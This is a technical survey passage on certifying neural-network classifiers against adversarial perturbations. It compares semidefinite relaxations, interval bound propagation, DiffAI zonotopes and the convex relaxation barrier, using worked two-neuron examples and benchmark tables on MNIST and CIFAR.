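The first step bounds how much g can rise along the straight line from x to x + δ. No pixel changes by more than ε, so g rises by at most ε times the largest ℓ₁ norm of its gradient in the allowed region. The gradient at x alone would not give a valid bound, because g may be steeper nearby.

The gradient is Wᵀdiag(v)s, where s has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The second step lets each entry of s take any value from 0 to 1, including combinations that no allowed input produces. It also writes the gradient's ℓ₁ norm as the gradient's largest dot product with a vector t whose entries lie between −1 and 1. The result is a quadratic program that resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

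The third step borrows a relaxation of MAXCUT that Goemans and Williamson published in 1995. After rescaling s to run from −1 to 1, we put 1, t and s into a single vector y. We then maximise ¼yᵀMy, a weighted sum of products of pairs of entries of y, where the matrix M depends only on the network's weights. The relaxation replaces the matrix yyᵀ with any positive semidefinite matrix P whose diagonal entries are at most 1. The objective becomes ¼⟨M, P⟩, where ⟨M, P⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. In effect, each number between −1 and 1 becomes a vector of length at most 1.

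In the two-neuron example, with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, the first two steps lose nothing. The gradient of z₁ + z₂ is (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂), and its ℓ₁ norm is at most 2, which is the exact maximum of z₁ + z₂. After the third step, the bound is the largest value of

½(2 + ‖s₁ + s₂‖ + ‖s₁ − s₂‖)

where s₁ and s₂ are now the rescaled entries. If they are numbers equal to 1 or −1, one of the two norms is 2 and the other is 0, so the total is 2. If they are perpendicular unit vectors, both norms are √2 and the total is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The triangles allow 3.

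### Training through an eigenvalue

M does not depend on the image, so one semidefinite program for each pair of classes covers the whole dataset. That makes 45 programs for the ten digit classes, while the triangle relaxation needs nine linear programs for every image. But each semidefinite program took about ten minutes to solve, which is far too slow to repeat during training.

Raghunathan and colleagues again avoided this with duality. For any vector c,

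max ⟨M, P⟩ ≤ D · λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(cᵢ, 0)

where D is the number of rows of M, and λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all eigenvalues are negative. The best c makes the two sides equal. Training adjusts c along with the network's weights, and each update needs only the top eigenvalue and its eigenvector, which standard iterative methods find quickly. As with the multipliers in Wong and Kolter's dual, a poor c loosens the bound but never makes it invalid. The values of c at the end of training gave certificates almost as good as solving the programs fully.

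On MNIST at ε = 0.1, this produced a network of 500 hidden units with a clean error of 4.2%, a PGD error of about 16% and a certified error of 35%. An adversarially trained network of the same size had a PGD error of 11% but a far higher certified error. Networks trained with a penalty on the spectral or Frobenius norm of the weights instead had PGD errors above 35%, so they were certainly less robust than the first network.

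Wong and Kolter supplied a network with the same architecture that they had trained on their own bound, which allowed a direct comparison:

| Network | PGD error | Certified error, January certificate | Certified error, linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the January certificate | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Trained by Wong and Kolter | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound is nearly useless on the network trained for the other. Raghunathan and colleagues called the two approaches comparable but complementary, and noted that neither bound is always tighter. With the same architecture, the certified errors are 35% and 26%, so much of the gap between 35% and Wong and Kolter's reported 5.82% comes from their convolutional network. But their method had the advantage that it could train such a network, while the January certificate only works with one hidden layer.

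### The November certificate: one matrix for all layers

*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), starts from a different description of the ReLU. The equation z = max(ẑ, 0) is equivalent to three conditions:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ ẑ,  z(z − ẑ) = 0

The third condition forces z to equal either 0 or ẑ, and the first two make it the larger of them. The input limits l ≤ x ≤ u are also equivalent to a quadratic condition, x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. Every condition then involves only single variables and products of two variables.

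We list the number 1, all the pixels and all the hidden outputs in one vector, and let P be the matrix of their pairwise products. The conditions are linear in the entries of P. The only remaining non-convex requirement is that P consist of such products, which means it must have rank one. The relaxation replaces this requirement with the weaker condition that P is positive semidefinite.

For networks with several hidden layers, the semidefinite relaxation applies the same constraints at each layer and adds quadratic limits on the hidden outputs. Raghunathan and colleagues took these limits from simple interval bounds. Without the limits, the certified error rose above 90%.

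### How the matrix links neurons

Because P contains dot products, we can picture every variable as a vector. A unit vector e represents the number 1, and a variable's value is its vector's component along e. The variable's square becomes the squared length of its vector, which can be larger than the square of its value because the vector can also have a component perpendicular to e.

The condition z(z − ẑ) = 0 now says that the vector z is perpendicular to z − ẑ. All such z lie on a sphere with one end of a diameter at the origin and the other at ẑ. The point of this sphere furthest in the direction of e gives the largest possible output:

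z·e ≤ ½(ẑ·e + ‖ẑ‖)

If ẑ points along e, this gives exactly ẑ. For a fixed value, the relaxation can overstate the output more as ẑ gets longer.

In the two-neuron example, x₁ and x₂ become vectors of length at most 1, with ẑ₁ = x₁ + x₂ and ẑ₂ = x₁ − x₂. These are the diagonals of a parallelogram, so

‖ẑ₁‖² + ‖ẑ₂‖² = 2‖x₁‖² + 2‖x₂‖² ≤ 4

The two lengths therefore add up to at most 2√2. Adding the limits on the two outputs gives

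z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁·e + √2 ≤ 1 + √2

The relaxation reaches this value when x₁ = e and x₂ is a unit vector perpendicular to e. Its bound on the margin is about b − 2.41, so it certifies the network with b = 2.5, a robust network that the triangles failed to certify.

The triangle relaxation wrongly allowed a solution in which both neurons output 1.5 on an input of 1. By the formula above, an output of 1.5 needs a vector ẑ of length 2. One neuron's vector can have this length, but then the squared lengths already add up to 4, so the other neuron's vector must be zero. The real network has the same trade-off. The "convex relaxation barrier" of Salman and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it concerns methods that relax each neuron separately.

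### Where the triangle is tighter

For a single ReLU, the semidefinite relaxation is often looser than the triangle. If a neuron's input ranges from −7 to 1, its true output is at most 1. The triangle gives the same upper bound, but the semidefinite relaxation allows outputs up to 1.33. It can be loose even for a neuron that is always on. If the input ranges from 1 to 3, it allows an output of 2.12 when the input, and therefore the true output, is 2.

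The two-neuron network shows both situations. The table gives upper bounds on z₁ + z₂ for three regions:

| Region | Exact | Triangles | January certificate | November certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| centre (0, 0), radius 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| centre (0.5, 0), radius 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.21 | 2.12 |
| centre (0.5, 0), radius 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.24 | 1.21 |

In the last row both neurons are always on, so the triangles are exact. The January certificate is looser there because its bound on the gradient allows for neurons switching off, even where they can't. The triangle's sloping side can also be added to the November program as an extra constraint, as later semidefinite verifiers do.

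The semidefinite bound's advantage over the triangle relaxation grows with the width of the network, at least for random weights. Raghunathan and colleagues considered a layer with d inputs and m neurons, weights of 1 or −1 chosen at random, and a region of radius 1 around zero. Each neuron's input then ranges from −d to d, so its triangle allows an output of d/2 when the input is zero, and the sum of the outputs can reach md/2. The semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m = d = n, the triangle bound grows like n², while the semidefinite bound grows no faster than n^1.5.

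### Certifying networks trained by other methods

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the November certificate on three "foreign" networks, whose training had not used it. Two were networks with 500 hidden units, one trained on the January certificate and one by Wong and Kolter. The third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units and came from adversarial training with PGD. All the figures are for 1,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.1:

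| | Trained on the January certificate | Trained by Wong and Kolter | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD error | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Certified error, November certificate | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Certified error, linear programming | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Certified error, January certificate | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The November certificate gave the lowest certified error on every network, even the two trained to suit another bound. Linear programming did well only on Wong and Kolter's network, where a typical image left about 20% of the hidden units unstable, compared with 75% on the network trained with the January certificate.

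The 100% figure for the adversarially trained network somewhat overstates the weakness of linear programming. Both methods took their bounds on the hidden neurons from intervals, and tighter bounds would have helped the linear program. When Salman and colleagues used a linear program to compute each hidden-neuron bound, their smaller adversarially trained network had a certified error of 61.59% at the same radius, still far above 18%.

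Some of the images without a certificate may really be vulnerable. PGD did not fool the adversarially trained network on many of them, but the average margin left after the attack was only 1.2, compared with 4.5 for certified images.

On a four-core processor, the semidefinite certificate took about 25 minutes per image and the linear program about 5. At that rate, a single pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images would take almost three years, so training on this certificate was impractical. The same program can handle convolutional networks if each convolution is written as an ordinary matrix, but it was then too large for the solvers of the time. This also limited how low the proven error rates could go, since Tjeng and colleagues had proved much lower worst-case errors for convolutional networks at the same radius.

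### When the relaxation is exact

In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) asked when the November relaxation is exact. The paper analyzes a modified attack problem, in which the attacker looks for the smallest Euclidean change to the input that brings the output within a distance ρ of a chosen target. The usual attack, which only needs another class to outscore the correct one, is the limit of this problem as ρ goes to infinity and the target moves away with it.

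Zhang determined exactly when the relaxation is loose for a single neuron. Suppose the target output is 1, the input starts at −a with a ≥ 0, and the attacker must bring the output within ρ of the target. The relaxation is loose exactly when 1/(1 + a) ≤ ρ < 1. For example, with a = 1 and ρ = 0.75, the attacker must raise the output to 0.25 and so must move the input by 1.25. The relaxation gives a minimum distance of about 1.15, which is a valid lower bound but less than the true minimum.

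For one hidden layer, the paper proves that the relaxation is exact under either of two conditions. The trivial condition is that ρ is so large that the original output is already close enough to the target. The other requires every target output to be positive, ρ to be small compared with the smallest target output, and the neurons' original inputs to be close enough to the target.

With several layers the relaxation is usually loose, which the paper explains using a network that applies the ReLU twice. The second ReLU changes nothing, since the first already removed any negative value. But the relaxation assigns the intermediate value its own vector, which can point sideways. The set of allowed vectors changes from a ball to a region bounded by a hyperbola, and a sideways vector in that region may need a smaller change to the input than the true solution. In tests on a small convolutional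 network, the relaxation of the modified problem was exact in up to 100% of cases for the first layer alone and in none for two or more layers.

However, a certificate only needs a bound tight enough to keep the margin positive, so the relaxation doesn't have to be exact. The adversarially trained network with three hidden layers had a certified error of 18% even though relaxations of such networks are generally loose. Exactness for one layer also doesn't extend to the usual attack problem, as shown by the gap between 2 and 2.41 in the two-neuron example.

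### Faster solvers

Standard interior-point solvers need time proportional to n⁶ and memory proportional to n⁴ for a network with n neurons, so doubling the network can multiply the time by 64 and the memory by 16. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) introduced a solver that needs memory proportional only to n. Like the January certificate, it works on a dual that needs only an extreme eigenvalue and gives a valid bound at every step. The solver finds the eigenvalue by multiplying the matrix by vectors, which it does with forward and backward passes through the network, so it never stores the matrix.

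This made it feasible to verify convolutional networks. For an adversarially trained network on MNIST at ε = 0.1, Dathathri and colleagues reduced the certified error to 12%, from 99% with linear programming. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, they reduced it from 94% to 60%. These are large gains for networks that weren't trained to be verifiable. But Wong, Schmidt and colleagues had already reached 3.67% and 46.11% at the same radii by training on the triangle bound, which is looser but requires less computation. That bound was therefore still the better choice for anyone free to choose how to train the network.

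Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, reduced the number of variables instead. Even one hidden layer of 200 neurons on MNIST needs a matrix with almost a million entries, so they wrote the matrix as the product of a thin matrix, with at most ten columns, and its transpose. The smaller problem is no longer convex and a solver may miss the best solution, but the multipliers it returns still yield a valid lower bound on the margin. On an adversarially trained network from Salman and colleagues' experiments, the certified error for perturbations of limited Euclidean length was 23.8%, and PGD attacks gave a lower bound of 22.6%. Linear programming certified an error of 79.1%, and α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that also splits the problem into cases, reached 32.8% before running out of time.

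Semidefinite relaxations suit Euclidean perturbations particularly well because the matrix can express a limit on the sum of squares directly. If the attacker in the two-neuron example can move a Euclidean distance of at most 1 from the origin, the vectors satisfy ‖x₁‖² + ‖x₂‖² ≤ 1. The lengths of ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ then add up to at most 2. The semidefinite bound on z₁ + z₂ is exactly 2, compared with 2.41 from the triangles. Methods that bound each neuron separately usually enclose the ball in a box first, and in n dimensions the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

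*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this to improve a fast linear method. It kept the slopes of the method's linear bounds but computed the constant terms from a small semidefinite program over the ball, which has a simple formula with one extra parameter per layer. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and a Euclidean radius of 8/255, the certified error fell from 97.5% to 36.5%, at 73 seconds per image. PGD gave a lower bound of 27.5% on the true robust error. The networks were trained to change slowly with the input, so these results don't describe ordinary networks. The shortcut is also less precise than a full semidefinite relaxation. On the smallest MNIST network, it gave a certified error of 67.5% in 2.5 seconds per image, while the full relaxation gave 47% in about 18 minutes per image.

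For perturbations limited in the maximum norm, full semidefinite programs were still slow in 2026. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, replaced the separate program for each rival class with a single one. It has an extra variable for each rival, equal to 1 for the class the attacker chooses and 0 for the others, which the relaxation treats like any other variable. They also removed stable neurons from the matrix. They compared this with the November 2018 program and with a 2021 method by Batten and colleagues, which splits the large matrix into smaller ones that each link two neighbouring layers. The table gives the average time per image on a 64-core machine and the number of correctly classified images certified:

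| Method | MNIST, nine layers of 100 neurons | MNIST, nine layers of 200 neurons | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 program | 1.9 hours | 13.6 hours | solver failed |
| Batten and colleagues | 9 minutes, 41 of 96 | 15 minutes, 56 of 100 | 20 hours for one image |
| Boyer and colleagues | 98 minutes, 25 of 96 | 84 minutes, 71 of 100 | 35 minutes, 121 of 139 |

The single program has an advantage with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. With ten classes, it is slower than the method of Batten and colleagues, and on the smaller MNIST network it also certifies fewer images. The radius on CIFAR-100 was only 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

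In a real network, the outputs z₁ and z₂ and the differences z₁ − ẑ₁ and z₂ − ẑ₂ can never be negative, so neither can the product of any two of them. The November program doesn't require this for products that involve different neurons, and its solution to the two-neuron example has an entry of about −0.21 for (z₁ − ẑ₁)(z₂ − ẑ₂). *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) studies a tighter "doubly non-negative" relaxation that rules out such entries, and uses the same two neurons to illustrate how it shrinks the allowed region. On hundreds of small random networks, the relaxation was exact in all but two cases. The paper's fast solver, which uses a two-column matrix, found the exact answer in 95% of cases on networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons. Proving that the solver has found the best solution still requires a semidefinite program as large as the original, and the paper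 leaves open whether the relaxation stays exact on larger, trained networks.

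## Interval bounds: the loosest relaxation, and the one that trained best

Bounding a network takes the least compute when you keep a separate interval for every neuron and work forward from the input. When Wong and Kolter tried this on their random network, the intervals for both outputs were hundreds of times as wide as the true ranges. In their appendix, they called such bounds "not of particular use" for robust classification. Eleven months later, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks on the same bounds and got lower certified errors than the linear-programming method at most of the radii they tested.

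### A centre and a radius for every neuron

The method is called interval bound propagation (IBP). Suppose each input to a linear layer lies within rⱼ of a centre μⱼ. The layer's outputs then have centres and radii

μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W|r

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. An output strays furthest from its centre when every input sits at whichever end of its interval suits the sign of its weight, and the second formula adds up those contributions. At the input, μ is the image x and every radius is ε.

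The ReLU is easier to handle using the two ends of the interval, l = μ′ − r′ and u = μ′ + r′. The ReLU never decreases, so its output lies between max(l, 0) and max(u, 0). The next layer's centre is the midpoint of these two numbers, and its radius is half the distance between them. The same rule works for any increasing activation function, such as the sigmoid.

Each linear layer takes two matrix products, one with W and one with |W|, so bounding the whole network takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions, however many pixels or unstable neurons there are. By contrast, Algorithm 1 needed an average of 905 vectors per image for the small MNIST network. On one graphics card, a pass through MNIST with that kind of network took Gowal and colleagues 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 3.5 seconds with IBP. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps took 8.5 seconds, and the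 linear-programming method took two minutes even with random projections.

IBP is less precise than the triangle relaxation because it lets a neuron's output take any value in its interval, whatever the input is. In the plane of the neuron's input and output, this replaces the triangle with a rectangle. IBP does this even for neurons that are always on, where the triangle relaxation is exact.

A rough calculation shows why Wong and Kolter's intervals were so wide. After the first hidden layer, every neuron in their random network has 100 incoming weights with a typical size of 0.1, whose absolute values add up to about 8. The ReLUs remove roughly half of the total radius, so the radius grows about fourfold with each layer, from about 0.056 in the first hidden layer to about 14 four layers later. The actual half-widths for the two outputs were 12.6 and 13.9. In the real network, most of the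 contributions from the incoming weights cancel.

The growth gets worse with depth. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020) warned in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* that in networks as deep as ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with skip connections, the numbers can overflow before the computer reaches the loss.

### Intervals on the two-neuron network

With x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, the input has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). The calculation then runs as follows:

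- both neurons receive inputs with centre 0 and radius 2, so between −2 and 2
- both outputs lie between 0 and 2, so they have centre 1 and radius 1
- the margin b − z₁ − z₂ has centre b − 2 and radius 2, so it lies between b − 4 and b

The intervals thus allow z₁ + z₂ to reach 4, although the true maximum is 2. For both neurons to output 2, x₂ would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. At b = 3.5, the true worst margin is 1.5, and the triangles prove a margin of at least 0.5. The interval bound is −0.5, so IBP gives no certificate. It certifies this network only when b is above 4.

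The table adds the interval bound on z₁ + z₂ to the earlier ones:

| Region | Exact | November 2018 semidefinite certificate | Triangles | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| centre (0, 0), radius 1 | 2 | 2.41 | 3 | 4 |
| centre (0.5, 0), radius 0.5 | 2 | 2.12 | 2.25 | 3 |
| centre (0.5, 0), radius 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.21 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

In the last row both neurons are always on and the network is linear, but the intervals are still too wide.

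### DiffAI: training with boxes and zonotopes

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev trained on intervals before Gowal and colleagues did, earlier in 2018. Their paper, *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, introduced a system called DiffAI, which applies abstract interpretation to the layers of a network. Abstract interpretation is a method from the 1970s for proving facts about computer programs. It encloses all the values a program could hold in a simple shape, then computes for each operation a new shape that is sure to contain every possible result. DiffAI's shapes are differentiable functions of the network's weights, so gradient descent can train on the resulting bound.

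The simplest shape is a box, which gives exactly the interval bounds. DiffAI also used zonotopes, which describe each neuron as a centre plus multiples of error terms that range from −1 to 1. Different neurons can share an error term. In the last row of the table above, the inputs to the two neurons are

ẑ₁ = 0.5 + 0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂,  ẑ₂ = 0.5 + 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂

When we add them, e₂ cancels and the sum is 1 + 0.2e₁, so its exact maximum is 1.2, whereas boxes give 1.4. DiffAI's "hybrid" zonotopes give every neuron one private error term, as in a box, and any number of shared ones. More shared terms make the bound tighter and the computation slower.

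In 2020, Mirman, Singh and Vechev let the network's designer choose where to add shared terms and where to drop them. With these changes, DiffAI could train ResNet-34, whereas earlier certified training had only reached networks of about 230,000 neurons.

### What Gowal and colleagues changed

Plain training on intervals was unstable. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, the conference version of the DeepMind paper by Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, describes a few adjustments that make it work.

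One of them tightens the bound itself. Gowal and colleagues fold the last linear layer into the margin before bounding it, instead of subtracting the rival class's highest possible score from the true class's lowest. Bounding the scores separately can give a looser bound because it ignores that both depend on the same hidden neurons. Suppose the last hidden layer has one neuron z between 0 and 2, and the scores are 3z + 1 for the true class and 2z for the rival. Separately, the first is at least 1 and the second at most 4, so the margin bound is −3. If we subtract the formulas first, the margin is z + 1, which is at least 1. The two-neuron network outputs its margin directly, so its bound of b − 4 already has this benefit.

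The training loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss:

L = κ · (loss on the unperturbed image) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the interval bounds)

For the two-neuron network with b = 3.5, the ordinary cross-entropy is 0.03 and the worst-case cross-entropy is 0.97, so the combined loss at κ = ½ is 0.50. Training starts at κ = 1, where only the ordinary cross-entropy counts, and gradually lowers κ. Gowal and colleagues tried final values of ½ and 0 and kept whichever worked better.

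Meanwhile, ε rises slowly from zero. On MNIST it stays at zero for the first 2,000 training steps and climbs over the next 10,000, while on CIFAR-10 the climb takes half of the 100,000 steps. Wong and Kolter needed a gradual increase only for some random starting weights, but interval training requires it. Without it, every MNIST network in a test at ε = 0.4 failed to train, and the best reached 11.35% accuracy, which a classifier gets by labeling every image "1".

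The last adjustment is to train at a larger radius than the test radius. On MNIST, the best network at a test radius of ε = 0.1 was trained at 0.2, and a network trained at 0.4 was the best at test radii of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the training radius was 10% larger than the test radius.

Gowal and colleagues also measured how much the folding and the choice of loss contribute. They trained ten networks of each kind on MNIST at ε = 0.4, and compared cross-entropy with softplus, the smooth penalty on each margin that DiffAI had used. The median certified errors, from interval bounds alone, were:

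| Network | Softplus | Softplus and folding | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy and folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30.09% | 26.21% | 25.67% | 24.94% |
| Medium | 20.24% | 19.96% | 18.10% | 18.02% |
| Large | 18.32% | 18.03% | 16.39% | 16.33% |

Folding helps the small network a good deal but hardly affects the large one. Network size matters more than either choice, and IBP needs little enough compute to train large networks. The large network has 230,000 hidden units, about five times as many as the medium one, and Gowal and colleagues could not get the linear-programming method to run on it.

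### Certified errors

A bound tends to give its best results on networks trained to suit it, so Gowal and colleagues checked their networks with the exact mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues. If that method did not resolve an image within ten minutes, they used a linear program instead, and they counted any image still unresolved as an error. The earlier results in the table come from Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, except at ε = 0.3, where Xiao and colleagues had the best earlier figure.

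| Dataset | Radius ε | Earlier clean error | Earlier certified error | IBP clean error | IBP PGD error | IBP certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.08% | 3.67% | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.67% | 19.32% | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 31.72% | 46.11% | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 71.33% | 78.22% | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |

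The gain at ε = 0.1 is smaller than it looks, because the 3.67% came from a relaxation rather than an exact verifier. When Gowal and colleagues retrained that architecture with the linear-programming method and verified it exactly, its certified error was 3.01%.

IBP does much better than earlier training at larger radii on MNIST. At ε = 0.4, the network trained with IBP had a clean error of 1.66% and a certified error of 14.88%. A small network that Tjeng and colleagues trained with Wong and Kolter's method at the same radius had a clean error of 26.13% and an exact worst-case error of 48.98%. Most of the small network's lost accuracy therefore came from its training method and size, and was avoidable even when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.4.

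The gap between PGD error and certified error is also small. At ε = 0.1 it is 12 images in 10,000, and at least some such gaps come from real attacks that PGD misses. For a medium network trained with IBP, 200 steps of PGD with ten restarts failed to change the label of one handwritten 8, but the exact solver found a perturbation that made the network label it a 2. That perturbation lay in a corner of the allowed region, and over much of the region the gradient pointed elsewhere.

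Gowal and colleagues also trained a network on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with the photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Its 1.8 million hidden units were too many for the exact solver, so the certificates came from the intervals alone. At ε = 1/255 the certified error was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for a classifier that always gives the same answer. As far as the researchers knew, this was the first ImageNet network with a non-trivial verified bound, but it is a poor classifier, with a clean error of 84.04%. An adversarially trained network had a clean error of 51.52% and a PGD error of 70.03%. It withstood PGD on about five times as many images as IBP could certify, but nobody could prove it was robust on any of them.

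### Small radii on CIFAR-10

At ε = 2/255 the linear-programming method held up better. Gowal and colleagues came within 0.02 points of their own retrained version of it (49.98% against 49.96%), but only with a network too large for that method, and the published 46.11% was still well ahead. Comparing networks of the same design makes the difference clearer. The table gives certified errors on CIFAR-10:

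| Radius ε | Network | Linear-programming method | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | small | 52.75% | 56.43% |
| 2/255 | medium | 46.59% | 54.78% |
| 8/255 | small | 79.25% | 72.93% |
| 8/255 | medium | 83.43% | 72.33% |

Only the IBP figures were obtained with the help of the exact verifier, so the linear-programming method's real lead at 2/255 is probably a little larger than this. Gowal and colleagues observed the same pattern on MNIST, where that method was competitive at small radii and fell behind quickly as the radius grew. This fits the triangle relaxation, which is nearly exact when few neurons are unstable, whereas intervals lose precision at any radius.

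### Reproducing the CIFAR-10 result

The most quoted certified error, 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, came from a network trained with an additional adversarial loss from PGD attacks. The published formula for the loss doesn't contain this term, but Gowal and colleagues told Zhang and colleagues about it when asked. Without the additional loss, the certified error was 72.91% with the exact verifier and 73.52% with intervals alone.

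That is still better than the 78.22% of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues. But an earlier DeepMind method, which trained a second network to choose the dual multipliers, had reached 73.33% at the slightly smaller radius of 0.03 (7.65/255). Intervals alone were therefore about level with the best previous result on this test, not ten points ahead. The evidence for an advance on MNIST is much stronger.

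The CIFAR-10 runs also took a lot of compute, even though each step took little. They made 3,200 passes through the data on 32 cores of Google's specialised AI chips, compared with 60 passes for Wong, Schmidt and colleagues. A shorter run of 350 passes gave a certified error of 71.70%, presumably also with the extra loss.

IBP also did not match the best adversarial training on this dataset. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained had a clean error of 12.70% and a PGD error of 52.96%, while the IBP network's PGD error under the same attack was 60.1%. Under a stronger attack, the IBP network's error was 65.23%. That was lower than the 75.95% of the adversarially trained network in the IBP study, but that network seems to have been a weak example.

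### How training tightens the intervals

Wong and Kolter judged intervals on a network with random weights. Gowal and colleagues argued that this is the wrong test, because training on a bound changes the weights until the bound is tight. Their main evidence compares the certified error from intervals alone with the one from the exact verifier, on the same trained networks:

| Dataset | Radius ε | Intervals alone | Exact verifier |
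|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

In most rows, the intervals certify nearly every image that the exact verifier can. The exception is CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where IBP also did worse than the linear-programming method. These figures only count certified images, so they don't show that the intervals are close to the true ranges. An interval can be several times too wide and still leave the margin positive.

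Gowal and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons on 13 points in a square, much like Wong and Kolter's toy problem. They plotted the network's actual range of outputs for inputs near one training point, along with the box that IBP computed to bound it. The box was far too large before training, but it had shrunk towards the true set by step 800.

The two-neuron network shows one way this can happen. Its intervals are loose because x₂ enters the two neurons with opposite signs, and the bound adds contributions that really cancel. Let the weight on x₂ be w, so that the neurons receive x₁ + wx₂ and x₁ − wx₂. The bounds on z₁ + z₂ are then:

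| Weight w | True maximum | Triangles | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The true worst case is the same in every row, so training against an attack like PGD doesn't push w in either direction. Training on interval bounds pushes w towards zero twice as hard as training on triangle bounds does. At w = 0 both bounds equal the true worst case, but the network no longer uses x₂.

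Real networks seem to lose capacity in a similar way. Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of their trained networks were extremely sparse. They concluded that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can learn, and so recommended larger networks. But on MNIST, the linear-programming method produced even sparser filters despite its tighter bound, so looseness alone doesn't determine how much capacity a network loses. A simple bound may also be easier for gradient descent to optimize.

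## The convex relaxation barrier

Triangles, the dual network and intervals all bound a network by replacing each ReLU with a simpler region that depends only on the range of that neuron's own input. By early 2019 at least half a dozen fast verifiers worked this way, though their inventors had described them in different terms, including linear programming, duality and abstract interpretation. Salman and colleagues put them into one framework and proved a limit on how tight their bounds can be. They then used more than 22 years of processor time to measure how far that limit is from the exact answer.

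### One framework for the fast verifiers

Let σ be an activation function, such as the ReLU or the sigmoid, and suppose a neuron computes z = σ(ẑ) for an input between l and u. The framework covers every method that replaces this equation with two limits:

σ₋(ẑ) ≤ z ≤ σ₊(ẑ)

Here σ₋ is a convex lower bound on σ between l and u, and σ₊ is a concave upper bound on the same interval. The region between them is convex, so minimizing the margin over the relaxed network is a convex problem. If both bounds are piecewise linear, it is a linear program.

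The tightest limits are the greatest convex function below σ and the smallest concave function above it. The region between them is the convex hull of the neuron's graph, which for the ReLU is the triangle. For the S-shaped function tanh, both limits are partly straight and partly curved over a wide range around zero. The upper limit runs straight from the left end of the graph to a point where it is tangent to the curve, then follows the curve.

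Salman and colleagues call the optimization problem with these limits the optimal layerwise relaxation. "Optimal" refers to each activation separately, not to the whole network.

The convex relaxation barrier is the smallest margin in the optimal layerwise relaxation. Its value depends on the network, the image and the radius. In the two-neuron network with inputs between −1 and 1, the barrier is b − 3 and the true worst margin is b − 2. If every neuron is stable, the barrier equals the true worst margin.

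### Two lines for each neuron

General-purpose solvers are slow, so most fast verifiers loosen the relaxation further. They keep only one upper line and one lower line for each neuron and substitute these lines backwards from the margin to the pixels. The same calculation reproduces Wong and Kolter's dual network. For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is normally the triangle's upper side, so the methods differ mainly in the slope α of the lower line, z ≥ αẑ.

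Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, made the two lines parallel, with slope u/(u − l). Their verifier, Fast-Lin, substitutes these lines into the network and gives the same bounds as Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1, which was derived from a dual. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) makes the same connection.

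DeepZ, the verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced, reaches these lines by a third route, using zonotopes as DiffAI does. A zonotope can only enclose the bent graph of a ReLU in a parallelogram, and the parallelogram with the smallest area has slope u/(u − l). With l = −2 and u = 2, each neuron in the example becomes

z = 0.5ẑ + 0.5 + 0.5e

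where e is a new error term between −1 and 1. Adding the two neurons gives x₁ + 1 plus two error terms of size 0.5, so the sum lies between −1 and 3, exactly as in Algorithm 1. In tests on a small MNIST network, DeepZ had the same precision as Fast-Lin and was up to 2.5 times as fast. It also allows for the computer's rounding errors, which Fast-Lin ignores.

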